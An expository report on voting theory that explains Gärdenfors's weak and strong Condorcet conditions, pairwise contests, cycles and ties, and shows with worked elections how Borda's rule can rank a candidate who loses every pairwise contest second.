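# The strong Condorcet condition, and how scoring rules can rank a candidate who loses every pairwise contest near the top

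## From ballots to pairwise contests

Voting theory studies methods for turning the opinions of a group's members into one decision. With two candidates, the group can choose the one more voters prefer. With three or more, several sensible methods can give different results from the same ballots, and much of the theory consists of conditions that a method ought to meet and proofs about which methods meet them. The conditions discussed here relate the results of head-to-head majority contests to a method's final ranking of all the candidates. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors formulated two of them in 1973, the weak and the strong Condorcet condition, and some well-known methods fail both.

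The subject goes back to two members of the French Royal Academy of Sciences, Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799) and the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794). Both compared candidates two at a time, but they disagreed about how to use the vote counts (Barnett 2020, *The French Connection*). Borda added up all the votes a candidate received against its rivals, while Condorcet used each count only to decide which of the two candidates had won.

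### Ballots and collective rankings

Here, a ballot is one voter's ranking of all the candidates from best to worst. On the ballot abc, a is first, b second and c last. As defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, a ranking is complete, meaning that it places one of any two candidates above the other, and transitive, meaning that if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c. Some authors let voters rank candidates as tied, but no voter does so in the elections below.

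A rule takes the ballots and returns a decision. Some rules return a winner or a set of joint winners. Others return a collective ranking, which is a single order of all the candidates, possibly with ties. Gärdenfors (1973), in *Positionalist Voting Functions*, works with rules that rank all the candidates and calls them voting functions. He mentions that other writers prefer "decision functions", which return only the set of winners.

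A collective ranking determines a winning set, which consists of the candidates at the top. Gärdenfors gives an example with four candidates in which the first two tie for the top place, the fourth comes next and the third is last, so the winning set consists of the first two. The full ranking can't be recovered from the winning set, because someone who knows only that a won can't tell whether b or c came second.

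That loss mattered in Borda and Condorcet's own Academy. In the years before the Revolution, its members voted on a ranked list of people to recommend for membership. The list went to the King, who could depart from its order or pick somebody not on it, so the lower places were part of the advice. A full ranking can also be needed where nobody votes. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, point out that an analyst who compares projects on several criteria faces nearly the same problem, with the criteria as voters and the projects as candidates.

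### The pairwise table

A pairwise contest compares two candidates by counting how many ballots rank each above the other. Borda considered holding a separate election for every pair, but he judged the idea awkward because the number of elections grows quickly. Three candidates make three pairs, five make ten, and n make n(n − 1)/2. These elections are unnecessary with ranked ballots, because one set of ballots gives the result for every pair.

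The following election has five voters and three candidates, and it will serve as the running example.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c |
| 2 | c, a, b |

The pairwise table has a row and a column for each candidate, and the cell in row a and column b holds the number of voters who rank a above b. Each abc ballot adds one vote to a over b, a over c, and b over c. Three voters cast that ballot, so each of those cells now holds 3. Each cab ballot adds one vote to c over a, c over b, and a over b. Two voters cast it, so the first two of these cells now hold 2, and a over b rises from 3 to 5. Nobody ranks b above a, so that cell stays at 0.

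| Votes for ↓ against → | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 5 | 3 |
| **b** | 0 | – | 3 |
| **c** | 2 | 2 | – |

Adding the two cells for each pair checks the arithmetic. Each ballot ranks either a above b or b above a, so the sum must equal the number of voters. Here 5 + 0, 3 + 2 and 3 + 2 all equal five.

In the table, a beats b by 5 to 0, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 3 to 2. A candidate's margin in a contest is the number of votes for it minus the number against it, so a has a margin of 5 over b and 1 over c, and b has a margin of 1 over c. The loser's margin is the negative of the winner's, so c has a margin of −1 against both a and b.

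### The candidate who wins every contest, and the one who loses every contest

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in pairwise contests, and a Condorcet loser is one who loses to every other candidate. In the five-voter election, a is the Condorcet winner and c is the Condorcet loser. An election can have at most one of each, because two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other and two Condorcet losers would have to lose to each other.

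The three results put b between a and c, giving the order a, b, c. This is the majority order, which pairwise contests produce when they contain no cycle. It shows who beat whom but not by how much. All five voters put a above b, while one voter changing sides could reverse either of c's losses. Also, c is ranked first on two ballots and b on none.

In this election one can spot the winner and the loser without any table. Three voters out of five rank a first, and a candidate with more than half of the first places beats everybody, since those same ballots place it above each rival in turn. By the same reasoning c, last on three ballots of five, must lose to everybody. But a candidate can be the Condorcet winner with far fewer first places. Condorcet's own first example, which Barnett translates, has 60 voters:

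| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 23 | A, C, B |
| 19 | B, C, A |
| 16 | C, B, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

B beats A by 35 to 25, with the votes of B's 19 supporters and 16 of C's 18. C beats A by 37 to 23, because all of B's supporters prefer C to A. C also beats B, by 41 to 19, because all of A's supporters prefer C to B. The majority order is C, B, A. Counting only first places reverses this order, with 23 for A, 19 for B and 18 for C. Condorcet took this as proof that the ordinary way of voting, in which each voter names one favourite without ranking the others, can produce a result that the majority does not want.

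Condorcet's and Borda's methods choose different winners in a four-candidate example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Of its 21 voters, three have the ballot ABCD, five ACBD, seven BDCA and six CBDA. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats A by 13 to 8, D by 14 to 7 and B by 11 to 10. B also beats A by 13 to 8, and it beats D by 21 to 0. On Condorcet's view, C should win even though it beats B by only one vote. Borda's method gives credit for every vote in every contest, so B's unanimous victory over D outweighs its narrow defeat by C, and B finishes first. Theorists still disagree about whether B or C has the better claim. Both camps accept that A is the Condorcet loser, since it loses all three contests by 13 to 8 despite having more first places than anyone else.

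### Cycles

The results of pairwise contests do not always form a ranking. The smallest example has three voters, with the ballots abc, bca and cab. The first and third voters rank a above b, so a beats b by 2 to 1. The first and second rank b above c, so b beats c by 2 to 1. The second and third rank c above a, so c beats a by 2 to 1. Every candidate wins one contest and loses one, so there is no Condorcet winner or Condorcet loser, and any order of the three candidates contradicts at least one majority.

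Each of the three ballots is transitive, but the majorities are inconsistent. This can happen because a different pair of voters makes up each majority, and no voter belongs to all three. Condorcet discovered this himself, and it is called Condorcet's paradox. In his example, again with 60 voters, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25, so the majorities in a cycle can be large. He still relied on pairwise contests, but proposed setting aside the results with the weakest majorities until the rest were consistent. His instructions were so brief that scholars still argue about what they mean. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, interprets them as a statistically correct rule for finding the ranking most likely to be right, assuming that voters are judging which candidate is best and sometimes make mistakes.

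If there are no ties, only a cycle can prevent a majority order. Without a cycle, we can start from any candidate and move to someone who beats it, then to someone who beats that one, and so on, without ever revisiting a candidate. Since there are finitely many candidates, the path must end at one whom nobody beats and who, without ties, beats everybody else. Ranking that candidate first and repeating the search among the rest produces a complete order in which everyone beats all the candidates below.

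With three candidates and no ties, a Condorcet winner rules out a cycle, because the one remaining contest settles second and third place. With four candidates, the other three can still form a cycle. For example, adding a candidate d at the top of all three ballots in the cycle above gives dabc, dbca and dcab. Now d beats every other candidate by 3 to 0 and is the Condorcet winner, but a, b and c still form a cycle. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) notes this possibility in its definitions. It matters for a full ranking because the contests then settle only first place. If d is instead at the bottom of all three ballots, the election has a Condorcet loser and no Condorcet winner.

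As the number of candidates grows, a smaller share of the possible combinations of pairwise results puts them in a consistent order. With three candidates and no ties, the three contests can come out in eight ways, of which six give an order and two give a cycle. For four candidates, Condorcet worked out that there are 64 combinations and only 24 orders. For five, there are 1,024 combinations and 120 orders. These counts are not probabilities. Bouyssou and colleagues report that if every ranking were equally likely, an assumption they consider questionable, an election with 25 voters and 11 candidates would lack a Condorcet winner about half the time.

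Political elections look very different from that model. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. The share was much lower, 73.62 percent, in 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Foley and Maskin (2025) review similar evidence from political elections, but caution that none of the elections they discuss used a method that elects the Condorcet winner. Under such a method, different candidates might stand and voters might fill in their ballots differently. A small committee ranking job applicants or grant proposals should probably not rely on the political figures at all.

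### Ties

An election can also lack a Condorcet winner because a contest ends level. Whether that can happen depends first of all on the number of voters. Suppose n voters cast strict ballots and v of them prefer a to b. The margin of a over b is v − (n − v), which equals 2v − n. Since 2v is even, the margin is odd when n is odd and even when n is even. A tie is a margin of zero, so an odd number of voters with strict ballots can never produce one, and an even number can. (If voters may put candidates level on the ballot, ties become possible with an odd number too.)

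This parity is the only restriction on the margins. A theorem of McGarvey, cited in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024), shows that every pattern of margins that are all odd or all even comes from some set of ballots. A rule for ranking candidates therefore has to handle every such pattern.

If one of the three abc voters in the running example stays home, two abc ballots and two cab ballots remain. Now a beats b by 4 to 0, a ties with c at 2 to 2, and b ties with c at 2 to 2. No candidate beats both rivals or loses to both, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner or a Condorcet loser. A weaker notion is that of an unbeaten candidate, one who beats or ties every other candidate. Both a and c are unbeaten here, even though c lost both of its contests when there were five voters.

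This report uses "Condorcet winner" only for a candidate who wins every pairwise contest outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the term for any candidate who beats or ties every other candidate. Under that definition, both a and c would be Condorcet winners in the four-voter election.

Ties can also prevent the majority results from forming a ranking, even when there is no cycle of victories. In the four-voter election, a ties with c, and c ties with b. A ranking that included both ties would also have to tie a with b, but every voter ranks a above b. So no collective ranking, even one that allows ties, can agree with all three results.

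## What a ranking owes to the pairwise contests

If one candidate beats all the others, most people would expect a collective ranking to put that candidate first. Gärdenfors turned this expectation into a formal condition and added a stricter one that also covers ties.

### The weak and strong Condorcet conditions

Let m(x, y) be the margin of x over y, and let T be the winning set of the collective ranking. Gärdenfors requires the following.

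- Weak Condorcet condition: if m(x, y) > 0 for every candidate y other than x, then T = {x}.
- Strong Condorcet condition: let U be the set of all candidates x such that m(x, y) ≥ 0 for every other candidate y. If U is not empty, then T = U.

Under the weak condition, a Condorcet winner must stand alone at the top. Under the strong condition, if there are any unbeaten candidates, the top must consist of exactly the set of those candidates, U. Gärdenfors describes a method that applies Borda's rule repeatedly and removes the last-placed candidates each time. He notes that it always puts the unbeaten candidates at the top but sometimes puts others beside them, which violates the strong condition.

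The strong condition implies the weak one. Suppose that a rule meets the strong condition and that x is a Condorcet winner. Then x beats everyone else and is the only unbeaten candidate, so U = {x}. The strong condition gives T = {x}, as the weak condition requires. The two conditions are equivalent when no pairwise contest is tied, as with an odd number of voters and strict ballots, because any unbeaten candidate has then beaten everyone else.

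Gärdenfors recommended neither condition. He wrote that politicians "worshipped" rules of this kind, probably because majority voting works well with two candidates. He also reported that critics called the Condorcet criterion "the principle of oppression by majority", because an apathetic majority can defeat an engaged minority. In the five-voter election, three voters put a above c and two put c above a. The three prevail even if they hardly care about the difference, because a ranked ballot doesn't record how strongly voters feel.

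### A tie that separates the two conditions

Suppose two voters cast the ballots xyz and yzx. Then x ties with both y and z, 1 to 1, while y beats z 2 to 0. The four-voter election in the previous section has the same pattern, with c, a and b in place of x, y and z.

Neither x nor y has lost a contest, so U = {x, y}. The strong condition requires x and y to tie for first, with z below them. Of the 13 possible rankings of three candidates, counting those with ties, only this one satisfies the condition. The weak condition doesn't apply, because no candidate beats both rivals. It therefore permits all 13 rankings, even those with z alone at the top, although both voters prefer y to z.

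The ranking that passes the strong condition puts x above z, although they tied. It also ranks x level with y, which is debatable because y has a unanimous victory and x has not beaten anyone. The condition depends only on which candidates are undefeated, so victories over other candidates make no difference.

### What both conditions leave open

Both conditions concern only the top of the ranking. In the five-voter election, whose majority order is a, b, c, each condition requires only that a be alone in first place. The ranking a, c, b therefore satisfies both, although it puts c, the Condorcet loser, second. If these were job applicants and a turned the job down, the committee would offer it to c, even though three of its five members prefer b to c.

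Neither condition applies when every candidate loses to someone, as in the earlier cycle of a, b and c with d at the bottom of all three ballots. There, even ranking d first violates neither condition. Under the strong condition, a Condorcet loser can come first only when no candidate is unbeaten. The weak condition also allows this in some cases where a candidate is unbeaten. If a and b tie with each other and both beat c, there is no Condorcet winner, so even c may come first.

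Cycles are rare in national polls, as they are in political elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, found cyclical majorities in only one of 253 electoral polls from 59 countries.

### Requirements for the rest of the ranking

Someone who intends to use the lower places can add further requirements to Gärdenfors's conditions. Four common ones are:

- Loser never first: a Condorcet loser is not at the top, even in a tie.
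- Loser last: a Condorcet loser stands alone in last place.
- Majority order: if the contests contain no ties and no cycle, the collective ranking is the majority order.
- Group above group: if all the candidates fall into two groups such that every member of one beats every member of the other, then everyone in the winning group stands above everyone in the losing group.

"Loser never first" is usually called the Condorcet loser criterion. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) defines it for rules that return a winning set, which must not include the loser. *BallotRank* adapts it to rules that rank everybody, which must not put the loser first. Both definitions allow the loser to come second. Nothing stricter can be required of a rule that returns only winners, but a rule that ranks everybody can also be required to put the loser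 last.

The justification for the majority-order requirement is that each place goes to the candidate who would be the Condorcet winner if everyone above withdrew. Electowiki's *Condorcet ranking* describes the order this way and gives a quick test for it, which is to count each candidate's pairwise victories and see whether the totals fall by one from each place to the next. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll had five victories, Bob Kiss four, Kurt Wright three, Dan Smith two, James Simpson one, and the write-in candidates, counted together, none. Montroll's five victories must be over everyone else, Kiss's four must be over everyone but Montroll, and so on down the list, so the totals identify the majority order.

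"Group above group" extends this idea to elections with cycles. In *An Extension of the Concordet Criterion and Kemeny Orders*, Truchon proposed that a candidate with a majority over another should finish ahead of it unless a cycle includes both. The formal version, which Electowiki quotes, divides the candidates into groups. Together, the groups must contain all the candidates. Otherwise, in the cycle of a, b and c, each candidate could count as a group of one, and the requirement would put a above b, b above c and c above a.

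With the ballots dabc, dbca and dcab, the requirement puts d above the other three candidates and leaves their order open. In a seven-candidate example on Electowiki, A, B and C form a cycle, and each beats the other four. D and E tie with each other and both beat F and G, which also tie with each other. The requirement puts A, B and C above D and E, and D and E above F and G. A rule can rank the candidates within each group in any order or leave them tied.

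The following table shows which requirements imply which, allowing for any number of candidates and for ties.

| Requirement | Other requirements it implies |
|---|---|
| Group above group | Weak condition, majority order, loser last, loser never first |
| Loser last | Loser never first |
| Strong condition | Weak condition |
| Weak condition | None |
| Majority order | None |
| Loser never first | None |

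The first row follows from choosing suitable groups. A Condorcet winner is a group of one that beats everyone else, so it must rank alone at the top, and a Condorcet loser must rank alone at the bottom because everyone else beats it. If there is a majority order, the candidates above any dividing line in it beat all those below, so applying the requirement at every line produces the whole order.

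The majority-order requirement does not imply the weak condition, because it applies only when the pairwise contests settle every place. With the ballots dabc, dbca and dcab, d wins every contest, but a, b and c form a cycle. There is therefore no majority order, and a rule could meet the requirement and still put d last. This cannot happen with three candidates and no ties. In that case, the requirement is equivalent to the weak condition and "loser last" together, since fixing the top and the bottom leaves only one place for the third candidate. The equivalence fails with four candidates. If their majority order is a, b, c, d, the ranking a, c, b, d meets the weak condition and puts the loser last, but it reverses the contest between b and c.

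A rule can satisfy either the weak condition or "loser never first" without satisfying the other. Borda's rule violates the weak condition but never puts the Condorcet loser first. Minimax, which chooses the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest, meets the weak condition but can choose the Condorcet loser.

"Group above group" implies the strong condition only when there are no ties. In the two-voter election above, x ties with both rivals, so any division into two groups separates x from a candidate it tied with. The group requirement does not apply, while the strong condition puts x and y together at the top. The two requirements never conflict, because an unbeaten candidate can't belong to a group that loses to another. A rule can satisfy both by ranking the unbeaten candidates first, then the rest of the winning group, then everyone else.

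### Competing uses of "strong" and "weak"

Other authors use "strong" and "weak" differently. Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, call an ordinary Condorcet winner a strong Condorcet winner. Their "strong Condorcet winner consistency" requires a rule to choose that candidate alone, which is almost the same as Gärdenfors's weak condition, except that they study rules that return only a winning set. The terms are reversed because Gärdenfors's adjectives describe how much the condition requires of a rule, while theirs describe how well the candidate has done. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) follows Barberà and Bossert's usage, while Lahiri (2023), in *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules*, uses "strict" instead of "strong".

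An unbeaten candidate is also called a weak Condorcet winner. Weak Condorcet winner consistency, as Barberà and Bossert define it, requires all the chosen candidates to be unbeaten if anyone is. It differs from Gärdenfors's strong condition in letting a rule leave out some unbeaten candidates. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) has a similar requirement for rules that return one winner, which cannot include several unbeaten candidates. The closest match for Gärdenfors's strong condition is Peter Fishburn's strict Condorcet principle, under which the winners are exactly the unbeaten candidates.

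Two other requirements have "strong" in their names. In *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021), a strongly Condorcet-consistent rule chooses a single winner if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and chooses that candidate. Ando, Sugimoto and Sukegawa (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Constructive Heuristics for the Linear Ordering Problem*, use a "strong Condorcet criterion" for rankings without ties, which requires the winner of each contest to be above the loser unless that victory is part of a cycle. If no contest is tied, this is equivalent to "group above group". With ties it can require more. In the two-voter election, it requires y to be above z, where the group requirement does not apply.

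These definitions are easiest to compare on a single election. Let six voters cast the ballots dabc, dbca, dcab, abcd, bcad and cabd. Three voters put d first and three put d last, so d ties with everyone at 3 to 3. The others form a cycle: a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 4 to 2. Candidate d is the only one unbeaten, but there is no Condorcet winner.

| Requirement called "strong" | What it requires in this election |
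|---|---|
| Gärdenfors's strong condition | d alone at the top |
| Strong consistency in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* | At least two winners |
| Strong winner consistency in Barberà and Bossert | Nothing |
| Strong criterion in Ando and colleagues | Nothing |

The first two requirements contradict each other, so no rule can meet both. Readers can't rely on a claim that a rule is "strongly Condorcet-consistent" without checking how the term is defined.

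### Candidates who only tie

The same election illustrates an objection from Barberà and Bossert. Candidate d ties with every other candidate, so it is both a weak Condorcet winner (it beats or ties with everyone) and a weak Condorcet loser (it loses to or ties with everyone). Anyone who wants to choose weak winners and exclude weak losers would have to both choose and exclude d. In the smallest example, two voters disagree about two candidates, which makes both candidates weak winners and weak losers.

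Barberà and Bossert argue that this problem is common and persists even when voters' preferences have a good deal of structure. In one of their examples, the candidates differ on two scales with five steps each. Every voter has an ideal position, and if one candidate lies between that position and another candidate, the voter prefers the one in between. Even so, the only unbeaten candidates tie with every other candidate.

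Reversing the ballots gives another reason to doubt the strong condition. If all six voters reverse their rankings, d still ties with everyone and the other three still form a cycle, in the opposite direction, so the strong condition puts d alone at the top both times. One might expect the collective ranking to reverse too, and Gärdenfors lists this as the duality condition, which Borda's rule meets. No rule can meet both conditions in this election. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, calls it strange for a rule to choose the same candidate after such a reversal, because that candidate then counts as both best and worst.

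Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* discusses a very similar election and notes a problem with clones, which are candidates who stand next to each other on every ballot. Here a, b and c are clones. If a ran without b and c, a and d would tie 3 to 3 and the strong condition would put both at the top. When all three run, each loses to another of the three, so the condition puts d alone at the top. The group loses its share of first place by entering more candidates. The weak condition avoids both problems because it does not apply to an election without a Condorcet winner.

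To avoid the contradiction, Barberà and Bossert define an intermediate Condorcet winner as a candidate who beats or ties with every other candidate and beats at least one. An intermediate Condorcet loser loses to or ties with every other candidate and loses to at least one. No candidate can be both, because an intermediate winner beats at least one candidate and an intermediate loser beats none. Barberà and Bossert require a rule to choose only intermediate winners when there are any, and never to choose an intermediate loser.

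In the two-voter election, y ties with x and beats z, so y is an intermediate winner. Candidate z is an intermediate loser, and x, who has two ties, is neither. A rule that meets the new requirement must choose y alone. Gärdenfors's strong condition requires choosing both x and y, so no rule can satisfy both conditions. The six-voter election has no intermediate winners or losers, so the new requirement allows any choice, including d.

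Barberà and Bossert prove that an election can lack an intermediate winner, meaning an unbeaten candidate with at least one victory, only if every contest is a tie or some contests form a cycle. The proof starts with the winner of a contest that is not a tie and uses the same kind of search that finds the top of a majority order. The search either stops at an intermediate winner or returns to an earlier candidate, which completes a cycle. If there is no intermediate winner, they propose repeatedly removing the intermediate losers until none are left, then applying some other rule to the remaining candidates.

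The new definition also has a problem, because a candidate whom every voter ranks last can affect whether another candidate is chosen. With the ballots xzyw and yxzw, x ties with y and beats z and w, while y ties with x and z and beats w. Both x and y are intermediate winners. But y's only victory is over w, whom both voters rank last, so y is no longer an intermediate winner if w withdraws. Barberà and Bossert also consider choosing only the intermediate winners with the most victories. This solves the problem by making x the sole winner whether or not w runs, but a candidate can now drop out of the winning set without losing ground to anyone on any ballot, because a rival has gained a victory over someone else.

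The set of all unbeaten candidates has neither defect. A newcomer whom everyone puts last cannot beat anybody, so it cannot change who else is unbeaten. An unbeaten candidate also remains unbeaten if no voter lowers it relative to any other candidate. These are advantages of Gärdenfors's strong condition, but under it a candidate who has beaten nobody can share first place or even hold it alone.

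## How Borda's rule can rank the loser of every contest second

Gärdenfors's two conditions depend only on who won or tied each pairwise contest, so a one-vote win has the same effect as a unanimous one. Borda's rule uses the number of votes each candidate gets in these contests, so it can rank a candidate who loses every contest above one who wins some.

### Points for places

Under Borda's rule, a candidate gets one point from each ballot for every candidate ranked below it. With three candidates, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. With k candidates, place r is worth k − r points. The collective ranking orders the candidates by their totals, called Borda scores, and candidates with equal scores tie.

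Borda presented the ideas behind the rule to the Academy in June 1770, and the Academy published his memoir, *On elections by ballot*, in 1784. He gave last place a fixed value and added the same amount for each place above it. He made the steps equal because a voter who ranks B between A and C has not said whether B is closer in merit to A or to C, so there is no reason to make one step larger than the other. He also treated the voters as equals, so a first place is worth the same on every ballot.

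Voters only rank the candidates, and Borda's rule assigns the points, so this argument doesn't assume that voters see the candidates as evenly spaced. Gärdenfors complains that critics mistake the rule for an attempt to add up how strongly people feel.

The starting value and the size of the step do not affect the ranking, so a scoring rule differs from Borda's only if its steps are unequal. Borda used 3, 2, 1 for three candidates. Saari's *The Borda dictionary* (1990) gives two rescaled versions of the four-candidate scale 3, 2, 1, 0: 22, 18, 14, 10, which multiplies each value by four and adds ten, and 3, 1, −1, −3, which doubles each value and subtracts three.

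The lower places in a Borda ranking can matter in practice. Fox and Bruyns (2025) report in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* that members of Kiribati's legislature have used the rule to select four presidential candidates from among themselves. The four highest scorers then went on to a national vote, so a candidate who came second advanced just as the winner did.

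### The score as a count of pairwise votes

A candidate's Borda score equals the total number of votes it receives in all its pairwise contests. If a ballot ranks x in place r, k − r candidates are below x, so x gets k − r points. The same ballot gives x one vote in its contest with each of those candidates and none in its contests with the candidates above. Each ballot therefore gives x as many points as votes, so the totals over all ballots are also equal. In the pairwise table, a candidate's Borda score is the sum of its row.

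Borda proved this for three candidates and wrote that it evidently held for more. The general proof is in *Methods of election*, a paper that the mathematician E. J. Nanson read in October 1882. In the part headed *Cases of More than Three Candidates*, Nanson notes that Borda stated the general result without proving it.

Borda worked through an example with 21 voters in both ways:

| Voters | Ballot |
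|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 7 | A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, A |

With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, A gets 37, B 42 and C 47. In the pairwise contests, A loses to both rivals by 8 to 13, for a total of 16 votes. B gets 13 votes against A and 8 against C, for a total of 21, and C gets 13 against each rival, for a total of 26. Each candidate's vote total is 21 lower than its points total because Borda gave a point even for last place, which adds one point per candidate on each of the 21 ballots. The differences between the candidates are therefore the same.

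Borda meant his example to discredit the ordinary method of voting, under which A would win with eight first places. His own rule ranks A, the Condorcet loser, last and puts the other two candidates in their majority order, so the example doesn't show that his rule's ranking can differ from the majority order.

The score can also be written in terms of margins. With n voters, x receives half of n votes against y, plus half its margin m(x, y). Adding up its k − 1 contests gives:

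Borda score of x = n(k − 1)/2 + half the sum of x's margins

The first term is the same for every candidate, so Borda's rule ranks the candidates by the sum of their margins. Gärdenfors defines the rule in this form. On each ballot, x's score is the number of candidates below x minus the number above, so the scores with three candidates are 2, 0 and −2.

### The scores in the five-voter election

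In the running example, three voters have the ballot abc and two have cab. Borda's rule gives these results:

| Candidate | Votes in its two contests | Borda score | Margins | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 against b, 3 against c | 8 | +5, +1 | +6 |
| c | 2 against a, 2 against b | 4 | −1, −1 | −2 |
| b | 0 against a, 3 against c | 3 | −5, +1 | −4 |

The collective ranking is a, c, b. Candidate c loses both its contests by 3 to 2, so it gets four votes in total. Candidate b beats c by 3 to 2 but loses to a by 5 to 0, so it gets only three votes and finishes behind c, the Condorcet loser.

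This ranking satisfies both of Gärdenfors's conditions but violates two of the further requirements in the previous section, "majority order" and "loser last".

How lopsided must the contests be for this to happen? Suppose there are three candidates and the majority order is a, b, c. Let a beat b by a margin of s and c by a margin of t, and let b beat c by a margin of u. The sum of c's margins is −t − u, and the sum of b's is u − s. So c finishes above b exactly when

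s > t + 2u.

The margin u counts twice because it raises b's total and lowers c's by the same amount. In the five-voter election, t and u are both 1, so t + 2u is 3, and s is greater at 5.

With three candidates, this result requires at least five voters. If the number of voters is odd, the margins are odd, so t and u are at least 1. Then s must be more than 3, and because it is odd, it must be at least 5, which requires at least five voters. If the number of voters is even, the margins are even, so t and u are at least 2. Then s must be at least 8, which requires at least eight voters.

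With exactly five voters, the ballots must be those of the running example, apart from a change of names. All five voters have to put a above b, and c has to lose each contest by a single vote. The three voters who put b above c must therefore have the ballot abc. Only these three can put a above c, so the other two must have the ballot cab.

### Removing a candidate

If a withdraws, Borda's rule reverses the order of b and c. Three ballots now read bc and two read cb, so b has 3 points and c has 2. Removing a's column from the pairwise table takes away the two votes c had won against a, but b loses nothing because it had won no votes against a.

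Removing a reverses the Borda ranking of b and c, although none of the five voters changes their mind about the two. On each of the two cab ballots, a stands between c and b, so c leads b by two points with a included and by one without. Each of the three abc ballots gives b a one-point lead over c in either case. Removing a therefore cuts c's total advantage on the cab ballots from four points to two, while b's on the abc ballots stays at three.

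So if the hiring committee recounted the same ballots without a, b would get the job, even though the list ranks c second.

Removing a candidate other than the winner can also change the order of the rest. In the four-candidate example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the Borda scores are 44 for B, 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D. If last-placed D withdraws, B loses the 21 votes it had won against D and falls to 23. C loses only 14, falls to 24 and wins. Gärdenfors has a three-voter example in which removing the last-placed candidate also reverses the top two.

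In the Encyclopedia's example, the Condorcet loser, A, finishes above D, although D beats A. D gets only 7 votes against C and none against B, so its two defeats lower its Borda score more than A's three defeats lower A's.

### Why the loser can never finish first

Borda's rule can't rank a Condorcet loser first, or even tied for first. With k candidates, each ballot distributes 0 + 1 + … + (k − 1) = k(k − 1)/2 points, so with n ballots, the candidates' average Borda score is n(k − 1)/2. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of its k − 1 contests, so its score, which is the sum of those votes, is below this average. Some other candidate must therefore score above the average and finish ahead of the Condorcet loser.

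This argument comes from Nanson, who used it to show that his own procedure, which repeatedly eliminates the candidates who are not above the average, never elects a Condorcet loser. The first half of the argument does not depend on elimination, so it applies directly to Borda's rule.

Similarly, a Condorcet winner can never finish last. If every voter reverses their ballot, the Condorcet winner becomes the Condorcet loser, and the Borda ranking reverses because each sum of margins changes sign. A Condorcet winner in last place would thus become a Condorcet loser in first place, which is impossible. The result also follows from the averages, since a Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in every contest and so scores above the average.

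Borda's rule therefore always ranks a Condorcet winner above a Condorcet loser when an election has both. If the Condorcet loser comes second in such an election, the candidate ahead of it must be the Condorcet winner, as in the five-voter example.

In *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, Doi and Nakamura (2026) credit the result about last place to J. H. Smith (1973) and the one about first place to Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976). Saari derives both from a geometric description of all the outcomes Borda's rule can produce. No other points scheme gives either guarantee.

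But Gärdenfors's conditions require much more than a guarantee against last place. Reversing the five ballots of the running example gives three cba and two bac. Candidate c then has three of the five first places and wins both of its pairwise contests, but its Borda score is 6, while b has 7 and a has 2. Borda's rule puts b first, which violates the weak Condorcet condition and therefore also the strong one.

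Nanson also proved a more general result, which helps explain why the loser can finish as high as second. If every candidate in a group beats every candidate outside it, the group's average score is above the average for all the candidates. Members average n/2 votes per contest against each other, and each gets more than n/2 against every outsider.

In the five-voter election, a and b form such a group against c. Their average score is 5.5, and the average across all three candidates is 5, but a has 8 points and b has only 3. The candidates who beat a Condorcet loser must have a higher average score than the loser. If one of them gets a large enough share of the points, all the others can finish below the loser.

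### Second out of ten

The loser can also come second when there are many more candidates. In one example, 24 voters rank ten candidates, called a, c and b₁ to b₈. Eleven voters rank c first, a second and then the eight b candidates. The other thirteen rank a first, then the eight b candidates, and c last.

The ballots rank the eight in rotation, starting with b₁, b₂, …, b₈, then b₂, …, b₈, b₁, and so on until each has been ahead of the other seven. Each of these orders appears on three ballots. It doesn't matter which ballots rank c first and which rank c last.

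| Candidate | Where its votes come from | Borda score | Compared with the average of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 24 against each of the eight, 13 against c | 205 | +97 |
| c | 11 against each of the other nine | 99 | −9 |
| Each of b₁ to b₈ | 84 against the other seven, 13 against c, 0 against a | 97 | −11 |

The figure of 84 comes from the rotation, which puts each b candidate in every position among the eight three times. Across all the ballots, the number of other b candidates ranked below it is therefore 3 × (7 + 6 + … + 0) = 84. Each b candidate gets one more vote from each of the thirteen ballots that put c last.

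Candidate c loses all nine of its pairwise contests by 13 to 11, and more than half of the voters rank it last. Borda's rule still ranks it second, two points ahead of eight candidates that beat it. The nine candidates other than c average 109 points, just above the overall average, but only a scores 109 or more.

The number of voters this arrangement needs depends on the total number of candidates, k, and the margin d by which c loses each contest. The sum of c's margins is −(k − 1)d. Each b candidate loses to a by n, the number of voters, and beats c by d, while its margins against the other b candidates sum to zero. Its total is therefore −n + d, and c ranks above the b candidates when n is greater than kd. With ten candidates and a margin of 2, that means more than 20 voters, and 24 is the first multiple of eight above 20. A larger field requires more voters or relatively narrower defeats,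 but the result is possible with any number of candidates.

If every ballot is reversed, Borda's rule ranks a Condorcet winner ninth out of ten. Candidate c is then first on 13 of the 24 ballots, a majority, and beats every rival by 13 to 11. Its score is 117, while each of the eight b candidates has 119 and a has 11.

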